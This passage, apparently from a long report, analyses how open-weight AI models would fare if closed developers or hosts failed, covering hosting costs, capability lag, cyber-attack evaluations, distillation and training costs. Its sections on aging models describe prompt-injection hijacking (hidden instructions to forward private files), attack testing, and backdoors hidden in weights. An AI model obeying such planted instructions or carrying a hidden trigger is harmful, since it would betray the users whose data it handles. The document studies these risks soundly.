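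The effect of a crash on a host would depend heavily on how it had paid for its chips. A host that rents by the month would benefit as rents fell, but one that had borrowed to buy chips in 2026, or signed a lease for several years, would be stuck with high costs while competitors cut prices. Hosts would also lose customers, since many customers are start-ups that rely on the same investors. As requests fall, the cost of each token rises, as it did in Patil's tests. A host in trouble would probably drop its less popular models first to run the rest at fuller capacity.

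The chips would still exist after their owner went bankrupt, and lenders would want income from them. On Matsuoka's assumptions, an H100 costs about $0.32 an hour to keep running, so any higher rent is better than switching it off. Patil paid more than twenty times as much. At $0.32 an hour, the busy server in his tests would produce a million tokens for one to two cents. Power suppliers and landlords would have to agree to keep the building open, and service could be interrupted for days or weeks while ownership was settled. But after a purely financial crash, people could most likely still get popular open-weight models from hosts, perhaps more cheaply, though not always from the same companies.

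### Whether cost per token is the right measure

In *No, local models will not win*, software engineer Sean Goedecke says he thinks local models will always be a minority choice. He estimates that running a model at home takes about 30 times the resources of running it in a data centre, because data centres process requests in batches and use more efficient chips. A B200 data-centre chip has nearly four times the memory bandwidth of a gaming card for the same power. He also argues that people choose the strongest model they can afford, so even if a laptop could run today's best model in a year, it would seem inadequate by then. He accepts that some users will want full control or have unreliable internet, and that local models would win if governments banned AI data centres.

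The evidence on cost supports him. Local running can cost more per token than a hosted model even for someone who already owns the hardware. Electricity alone comes to $0.50 per million tokens on the clinic's machine, while hosted DeepSeek V4 Flash charges $0.28 for output. The usual reply, that cost per token stops mattering once someone owns the hardware, therefore goes too far. *Running LLMs locally vs paying for an API* makes this argument, concluding from an example in which the owner pays only $8.60 a month for electricity that local running wins at almost any volume. But these sums are trivial for a person or a small office. Many people also already own a gaming PC or a recent laptop and can run a small model on it for almost nothing extra.

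Privacy is a stronger reason. A clinic may not be allowed, or may not want, to send patients' notes to an outside company, and 27 cents a letter is little compared with the cost of the doctor's time. adlrocha gives another reason. He noticed that he picks weaker models and runs fewer of them when he pays for each token, and he thinks he might use AI quite differently on a machine with no per-token charge.

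He also describes a local computer as insurance against losing access, and admits that it looks like a bad deal on a spreadsheet. *Portents Of Doom* similarly argues that, after the June order against Anthropic, companies will have to run their most important systems on open-weight models and their own hardware. It also claims that in-house hardware will be relatively cheap, but this is true only for companies that can keep the hardware busy. A rented server or a second host would protect against many of the same failures.

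The value of the insurance depends on what goes wrong. In a financial crash, hosts would probably keep running and hardware would get cheaper, so the clinic could save a copy of the weights now and buy a machine later if it needed one. If a government order closed the hosts while memory was still scarce, many buyers would want graphics cards at once, and a clinic that had waited might pay far more than $6,000 for one or find none for sale.

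## How capable the surviving models would be

A clinic that buys a graphics card or pays a hosting company still gets only the models that developers have already published. Those may be good enough for writing referral letters. Programmers and researchers would lose more, because they use closed models for jobs that no model could do a year ago.

People usually express the difference between open-weight and closed models as a lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to match the performance a closed model has reached. Estimates for 2026 range from two to ten months, largely because they measure different things.

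### Measuring a lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single index. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on this index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

Epoch made this kind of comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using the best open-weight model available on that day. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times on random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this lenient rule, open-weight models lagged by four months on average. The average lag was six months when the open-weight model had to have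 the higher score. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The measured lag also depends on the date. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. A model's lag is shortest on the day it comes out, so launch-day figures are lower than an average over all days would be. Raschka's launch-day figures for other models show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

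Cloutier and colleagues timed how long open-weight developers took to match particular closed models. Matching o1-preview, which began the era of "reasoning" models when OpenAI released it in 2024, took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks using tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues think that a closed developer jumps ahead with each big advance, and that others then work out how it was done and catch up. They also conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but the evidence for this is thin because it covers only three eras and they chose which models and tests represented each one.

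Mozilla based its estimate on the length of tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails at it half the time. In Mozilla's analysis of METR's data, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and the closed models' limit was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag follows from these two numbers:

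> lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio of task lengths) = 5.5 × 0.8 ≈ 4.4 months

This is close to Epoch's average, though it comes from some of the same data. In practice, this lag means that if the best closed model can do a job that takes a person twelve hours, the best open-weight model can do one that takes about seven.

### Public and private tests

Open-weight models look further behind on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. A comparison of nine public and eight private benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same. The recent lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

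The most likely explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests. They may train on very similar tasks, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. All developers have some reason to do this, but closed developers also learn where their models fail from the work of many paying customers. If this explanation is right, the lag in everyday use could be longer than even the lag on private tests.

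The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published an unusually clear example. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June, with several closed models. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
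| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| ExploitBench: attacking a browser component | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench: rewriting a program in another language | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 appeared to have caught up on the science questions, but it scored little more than half as much as GPT-5.5 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

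Secrecy can't explain everything, because GLM-5.2 also did badly on ExploitBench, which is public. Difficulty also matters. All four models score above 90% on the science questions, which leaves almost no room for a better model to stand out, while ExploitBench and PortBench are hard enough to separate them.

Some private tests may exaggerate the lag. Testers often use third-party hosts to keep the questions away from the model's developer, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. CAISI judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It had put an earlier open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

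All these estimates leave out closed models that only their developers can use. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Counting unreleased models would lengthen the lag. This makes sense when comparing what companies or governments can do, but less sense for the customers of a failed developer, who never had those models.

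### Short tasks and long attacks

Some of the most careful outside testing of open-weight models has been on cyberattacks. The results are also useful outside security, because a long attack requires the same persistence as other long tasks.

In July 2026 AISI reported tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. Open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind the best closed models.

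GLM-5.2 was further behind on AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Over ten runs, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not a frontier model for cyberattacks. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of the plan.

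At the developers' own prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, compared with $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the open-weight V4-Pro. DeepSeek has since raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, according to Mozilla, but someone could still make many attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed and failures do no harm. On a real network, a failed attack may alert the defenders.

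In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a multi-step cyberattack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven runs out of ten.

A small difference in reliability can produce a large difference in results over so many steps. If every step has the same chance of success and one failure ends the attack, a model that succeeds at 93% of steps would complete all 32 about 10% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% would do so about 72% of the time. In real runs a model can retry failed steps, which improves its chances, but a model that looks nearly equal to a stronger one on short tasks can still fail at most long ones.

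The security company Irregular reached a similar view after running K3 on its own hardware. Its paper *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did well on self-contained technical tasks and was the first open-weight model to solve one of the company's multi-stage scenarios. K3 solved nothing in a third set of tests, which required finding new vulnerabilities in real systems. Irregular attributes the remaining gap mostly to reliability over long jobs and much less to a lack of security knowledge.

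AISI had warned that its July results couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match the big jump that closed models made in April. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which followed in August, partly matched that jump. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that it could build complete attacks on software by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to do in April. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they had no obvious reason to overstate a rival's ability. Their finding doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 was as good at this as Mythos Preview. In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index and scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

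The lag is similar in at least one area unrelated to security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about its assembly.

### The best model for one graphics card

Nearly all these results are for models that need a server. The clinic has a single graphics card, so the best open-weight model is a poor guide to how capable its own model would be.

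Mozilla compared the best models for different kinds of hardware in September 2026, using a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model of any size scored three points below the leading closed model. The best that fits on a single server scored ten points below it, and the best for a single GPU scored 23 points below. Moving from a large cluster to one GPU therefore means losing far more capability than moving from the best closed model to the best open-weight one. Owners of gaming cards may lose even more, because some data-centre GPUs have several times as much memory as those cards.

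Epoch AI's older estimate that models on gaming cards lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months can conceal a large gap in capability. In Epoch's data, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters, released in July 2025, scored 53 on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December, but GPT-5, released about a week after the Qwen model, scored 69. Epoch also warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

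The same range may not apply now that the strongest open-weight models are much larger, and Mozilla's scores can't be converted into months. Those scores suggest that an individual cut off from every closed service and every host would lose a lot of capability, while a hospital group with a good server would lose much less.

### Why months are a poor measure

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days between 4 November and 3 December because that much time had passed, and it would have grown as much if no developer had released anything.

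On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index that Raschka used, and K3.1 Pro scored 337. If every developer stopped work that day, K3.1 Pro would be more than two years "behind" two years later, but the gap would still be 31 points. There might also be no closed model left in service to compare it with. The lag is therefore a poor measure of the capability left after an industry-wide crash, and the level that open-weight models had already reached is a better one. By Raschka's measure, that level was roughly what Anthropic's paying customers had got from Claude Fable 5.1 at the beginning of September.

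The gap in points also grows if the frontier keeps advancing. In late April, Kimi K2.6 was about 8 points below the best closed model on Epoch's index. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, about 22 points above K2.6 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). For comparison, the original GPT-4 and GPT-5, released more than two years apart, differ by 24 points. Epoch recalculates the index as new results come in, so scores from different months may not be exactly comparable, but the gap has clearly grown a great deal.

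A month of lag also now means a larger gap in capability than it used to. The highest score for a closed model on Epoch's index rose by about 9 points in the eight and a half months to late April 2026, and by about 15 in the six and a half months after that. Even if open-weight developers had stayed exactly four months behind throughout, the gap between their models and the best closed ones would have widened.

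How long a frozen model remains good enough depends on whether its user is competing with anyone. The clinic could use one for years, because other people's better models don't make its letters harder to write. A company that uses an open-weight model to protect its network may face attackers with something newer, so its model could become inadequate within months even though it works exactly as well as before.

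### How a frozen model ages

There is little direct evidence on how quickly an old model becomes less useful, and it probably varies a lot between jobs.

A model that lacks information about a new drug may still present outdated advice as certain. The risk is modest for a referral letter, because most of the facts come from the doctor's note. It would be much greater for someone who asked the same model which drug to prescribe, and it would grow every year as the model's information aged.

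**Flaws that nobody fixes.** A model that reads email or documents can come across text written to hijack it, such as a hidden instruction to forward private files. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

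Attackers gain an advantage over time because anyone can download the same weights, practise on them in private for as long as they like, and then use a successful attack against everyone who runs that model. The developer of a closed model can respond by retraining it or adding a filter, but once an open-weight model's developer has shut down, each user has to find their own defence.

A model also learns to use the software that existed when it was trained. It writes code for the versions of programming tools in its training data, and that code may fail if a later version renames a command. An agent that books appointments through a website could stop working after a redesign. Writing the clinic's letters should be less affected because it depends on little besides the program that runs the model.

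### What users could restore

Search is the simplest remedy for outdated knowledge. The clinic could keep a folder of current guidelines. When a doctor makes a request, a program finds the relevant passages and adds them to the text that the model receives. The model then only has to read the new rule and apply it, and the clinic can update the folder without changing the model's weights. Web search works the same way, as long as the search company is still in business.

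The program has to choose the passages well, because open-weight models can struggle with very long texts. Mozilla cites a test in which models look for several separate facts in a million-token text. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. So giving the model two relevant pages would probably serve the clinic better than giving it the whole library.

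Good surrounding software can also make a model more useful. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work and Anthropic has built better products around its model, such as the coding program Claude Code. Other people can write such programs, and free ones already exist, but if Anthropic failed, some users of open-weight models would also need to replace Claude Code. For example, KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, a test of hard software projects, while running inside Claude Code.

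Software can also limit the damage from unfixed flaws. If the clinic's program lets the model write letters but not send them or open other files, a hijacked model can do little more than write a bad letter, which the doctor should notice. This protection makes an agent much less useful, since an agent needs permission to act.

Further training can do more than any of these. Doctorow's suggestion that people could get much more out of existing models looks stronger after GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier and ranked only fifth on FrontierSWE. Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to new artificial training environments and more reinforcement learning, which has a model practise tasks and rewards success. A base model can therefore still have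 a lot of unused potential when its developer stops working on it.

However, Z.ai had the team that built the model, a large supply of chips and a business reason to use them. A hospital group could afford to fine-tune a smaller model on its own letters, but it couldn't repeat what Z.ai did. Fine-tuning also teaches a model a format or a way of working more reliably than it adds facts, so the clinic would still need its folder of guidelines. Nobody knows how much this kind of training can improve an old base model before a new one is needed. It's also uncertain whether anyone would pay for more training or a new base model after a crash.

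### What the surviving models could do

The clinic could keep running a model on its graphics card to draft letters, summarise notes and answer questions about documents it is given. By mid-2025, models of this size had matched a late-2024 frontier reasoning model on general tests. They would be a poor choice for long jobs that nobody checks.

People with a server, or access to a hosted one, could still do a good deal of professional programming. Kimi K3 debuted in first place in a ranking where developers judge web pages without knowing which model wrote the code. On a test of work in a command-line terminal, it scored 88.3, half a point behind a leading closed model. Mozilla notes that most such figures come from the models' own developers. The PortBench results are a reason for more caution about large, unfamiliar projects, although CAISI ran that test before GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro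 came out.

Open-weight models can also do security work that safeguards block on closed models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards prevented American frontier models from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Companies could still use an open-weight model this way if the large developers failed.

Attackers would have the surviving models too, and open-weight models are quickly getting better at hacking. In the July tests, Kimi K3 could not gain full control of a browser component in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about half. By October, GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had the model start from security fixes that Firefox's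 developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Exploiting a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but the harm clearly matters, and withdrawing every closed model would not prevent it.

People would notice the loss most in long, unsupervised or specialised work. On a test of professional tasks graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3, so graders would prefer Fable's work in about 63% of direct comparisons. An office that switched to K3 would get somewhat worse results fairly often, but it could carry on. It would have more trouble replacing a closed model that worked alone for a day, because a few more mistakes can ruin the whole job.

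Some work would hardly change, because AI can't yet take it over. Epoch gave six AI models eleven of its own staff's tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that none of the models was ready to replace the staff.

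## Whether anyone would keep training open-weight models

The clinic can keep using its present model for years, but it will get a better one only if somebody trains it and publishes the weights. Companies have a reason not to do this, since training a large model costs millions of dollars and, once the weights are public, any host can sell access to the model without having paid for the training.

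### Who publishes weights, and why

A few Chinese companies train most of the strongest open-weight models, and they fund this work in different ways. Alibaba publishes Qwen models to sell cloud services, according to Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026). Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, so the company could put research ahead of sales. Moonshot AI and Z.ai have no larger business behind them and sell access to their own models. For them, free downloads are probably the cheapest way to get foreign programmers to try an unfamiliar start-up's models.

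The Chinese state has reasons to approve of open-weight models. *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, presented Kimi K3 as a challenge to an "oligopoly" of closed Western developers. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that open models make it cheap to put AI into Chinese factories, logistics and robots.

Amazon, which released Ergo, rents out servers that can run open-weight models, and Nvidia sells the chips inside them, so both can profit from a model that earns nothing itself. Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that Reflection, an American start-up backed by Nvidia, unveiled an open model in October to compete with the Chinese ones. In France, Mistral sells to companies and governments that want a European supplier and would rather not depend on anyone else's servers.

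Public and non-profit developers don't need sales. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, makes the Olmo models. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre made Apertus, the Swiss national model, and a university in Abu Dhabi made K2-Horizon. All of them publish their data and training code as well as the weights, but their models are usually well behind the best Chinese ones.

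### A third of the use, 4% of the revenue

Open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use and 4% of the revenue, according to Mozilla. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites other figures from the same Mozilla report but puts the share of use at 20%. For the same amount of use, closed models earn about twelve times as much as open ones if the open share is a third, and about six times as much if it is 20%. Both shares may overstate how much people use open models. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, says that Mozilla analysed data from OpenRouter, and that most people who use Claude or ChatGPT go directly to the company.

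Low prices explain part of this. Huxiu cites estimates that most leading Chinese models complete a standard task for 4 to 50 cents, while the top Claude models cost $2 to $4. Much of the money people do pay goes to other companies. In one 24-hour period in September, outside hosts handled about 75% of the GLM-5 tokens on OpenRouter, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). Those hosts don't have to pay Z.ai, which developed GLM-5, unless the licence requires it.

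The table combines estimates of the developers' earnings by the research firm Rhodium Group, as given by Huxiu and by ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, and research and training have to be paid for out of it.

| Developer | Annualised revenue, mid-2026 | Gross margin | Company value ÷ revenue |
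|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (AI models only) | $2.4 billion | – | – |
| Z.ai | $1.6 billion | 26% | 46 |
| Moonshot AI | $1 billion | – | 50 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% | – |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | 45% | 163 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | – | 34 |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% | 21 |

Z.ai's annualised revenue grew more than twentyfold, from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion by August. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives a higher figure, $1.8 billion, which Z.ai disclosed to investors. At a margin of 26%, $1.6 billion would leave about $400 million a year for everything else. But its access to money is fragile. Fortune (2026) reported that Z.ai's shares had risen more than 1,100% by mid-July, then fell 40% in two days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

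These companies are funded mostly by investment. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, including stock-market listings. They raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in all of 2025.

Much of DeepSeek's price rise in August came from ending a discount. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports that the price of a million output tokens from V4-Pro went from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak hours and half that at other times. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* gives the discounted price as 6 yuan, which implies a full price of about 24 yuan. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) gives the new peak price as 27 yuan. DeepSeek also had more demand than it had chips to serve, so the rise is at least as much a sign of scarce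 hardware as of a failing business. DeepSeek can't raise prices much further while other hosts have the chips to undercut it.

DeepSeek's founder gave a better reason to doubt that anyone would keep training open-weight models in November, saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quoted the remark a few weeks after reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, which is only about a quarter of the cash OpenAI expects to burn this year.

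The richer companies behind the Chinese developers are also financially stretched. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) forecasts that Chinese AI infrastructure spending will double in 2026 to $139 billion, and revenue from AI models covers less than 8% of that. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of the year, down from 170 billion a year earlier. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the report, thinks a lack of money will probably constrain Chinese AI more than the shortage of chips in the long run, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026).

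### Owners who change their minds

A developer can stop publishing weights without going bankrupt or being bought. On 3 August Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish its weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November it launched a successor of the same size, 2.4 trillion parameters, but kept the weights closed. Earlier flagships in the family had been open (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba most likely kept the new weights closed because nobody else can host a closed flagship, so every paying customer has to come to Alibaba.

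Meta has changed course twice on open weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By this spring the company was reportedly preparing a closed model. In October it released an 816-billion-parameter open-weight model that, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), can run on two well-equipped Mac Studio desktops. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, so presumably some companies will have to pay.

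A company that is behind its competitors has less to lose by giving its model away and more to gain from the attention. This would explain why Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's R1 came out, and perhaps why Meta returned to open weights. It doesn't explain why Moonshot, which has the strongest open-weight model, still published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

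### Keeping up with a tenth of the computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines three ways in which developers with much smaller computing budgets could stay close to the frontier. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. A new method that makes everyone's training twice as efficient, for example, leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

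Poorer developers have invented their own methods. DeepSeek found a way to compress the model's stored record of a text (the KV cache), and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less computation because it scores a model's answers against one another instead of training a second model to judge them. But finding such methods takes experiments, which use most of a developer's computing budget. Richer companies can run more experiments and pay staff more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch suspects the richer companies innovate faster, if anything.

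Copying an advance is easier than making it first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. Knowing that an approach works helps in itself, because a company can then invest in it with less fear of wasting money. But the copier still needs perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader moves on during that time. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently haven't learned everything they need from copying. The leaders can also copy the followers' advances, especially when the followers' models are open.

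Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, has the best claim to help the poorer side more. After training R1, DeepSeek used its answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch lists the results, in per cent:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
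| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on the MATH problems but less than half of its score on the science questions, where guessing would get 25%. Distillation can pass on a narrow skill very cheaply but is much worse at fitting broad knowledge into a small model. Epoch would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could do everything the teacher can.

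Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens of its output. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way.

Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the computing a developer needs severalfold, but by less than a factor of ten. The evidence is thin. Olmo 3 outperformed other open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so a factor of six is more of an upper limit on the savings. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. A developer that wants a strong reasoning model will probably still have to run large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

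### What the open developers would lose

If this analysis is right, open-weight developers depend partly on the closed companies they compete with. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stopped, Moonshot would lose the strongest models it could learn from. It would also no longer see from other companies' launches which approaches were worth trying, so it would have to find out through its own experiments, including the failed ones, with a much smaller computing budget. Moonshot would be at the frontier instead of a few months behind it, but its models would probably improve more slowly than they do now.

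Open-weight releases therefore can't be relied on to continue at today's pace after the closed developers are gone. How much they would slow is unknown, because Epoch's estimate is about computing and nobody has converted it into months of progress.

However, the open-weight developers would gain customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $105 billion. If a tenth of that went to the five Chinese open-weight developers in the table, their combined revenue of $6.3 billion would more than double. In a crash, though, customers would spend less overall, and hosts would take some of that spending.

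#### Old models as teachers

The R1 experiment is good evidence against the worry about distillation. The teacher was an open-weight model and the students started from another company's open weights, so anyone with the files could have run it without help from a closed developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro could still be used to train smaller models for decades. Answers that developers have already collected from Claude and GPT models would survive too.

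An old teacher model can't easily produce a student model much better than itself. That takes more reinforcement learning, which Z.ai used to make GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2's base model. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer by running a program or verifying a proof. If the closed developers were gone, open models might therefore keep improving at programming and mathematics for longer than at tasks like writing a tactful letter to a patient.

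#### Staff and states

People who lose their jobs at a closed developer can take what they know elsewhere. Researchers have already moved from OpenAI to Mistral, for example. Laid-off staff would know which ideas had failed, which is information companies rarely publish, and they would be cheaper to hire in a crash. They couldn't legally take code or confidential training methods, and whoever bought the failed company's trade secrets could sue if they did. But it is hard to stop people from using what they remember about failed experiments.

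Governments might also fund training. State-owned funds and similar institutions already provide about a quarter of direct investment in China's AI industry, according to ifeng, and Mozilla reports public investment in open AI by the EU, Canada and India. It is harder to say whether a government would publish a model it paid for. Lin and colleagues distinguish openness (who can get a model and its ingredients) from sovereignty (who controls it). A ministry of defence could easily want to control a model without releasing it.

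### What the weights leave out

Weights alone can be what Lin and colleagues call a "dead end", because nobody outside the developer has what they need to rebuild the model. If part of Kimi K3's pre-training data turned out to be false or unlawful, only Moonshot could remove it and retrain the model. Lin and colleagues add that a model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, and that even if further training fixes every fault people test for, others may remain.

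A fully open release lets others start from any point in the training process. A university could take the finished dataset and change the architecture, or take a half-trained model and finish training it on medical text. Lin and colleagues suggest labelling each step with the amount of computing it needs, so that a group could see which steps it has the resources to repeat.

Many "open" training recipes use a closed model at some step, which would matter a great deal after a crash. If the closed model only wrote a set of practice questions, and those questions are public, the recipe still works after the model's developer has closed. But a recipe that sends every answer to the closed model for grading during training stops working when that service shuts down.

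Their own recipe avoids both. They trained a family of small models called Gaggle from scratch, using only a handful of GPUs for most of the work. They trained the models first on public text, then on public examples of search results that people had judged relevant or not. Gaggle models are rerankers, which reorder search results to put the most useful first. The clinic could use one to choose passages from its folder of guidelines, but not to write letters. Lin and colleagues call it "unrealistic" to compete with industry in every area.

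### What training costs

Published cost figures are hard to compare, because some cover one training run and others a whole research programme. A standard rule of thumb gives a rough answer for a single run:

> arithmetic operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. An H100 running at 40% of its maximum rate, which is fairly good in practice, does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The table uses two hourly rents, the $6.98 that Patil paid for an H100 and $1, which is a guess at the rent after a crash. At that point, a paid-off H100 would cost about $0.32 an hour to keep running.

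| Job | Operations | H100 hours | At $6.98 an hour | At $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 31B model on 10,000 old letters and notes, three times over | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 10 | $70 | $10 |
| Distil R1 into a 32B model, 4 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 540 | $3,800 | $540 |
| Continue training a 31B model on 100 billion new tokens | 1.9 × 10²² | 13,000 | $91,000 | $13,000 |
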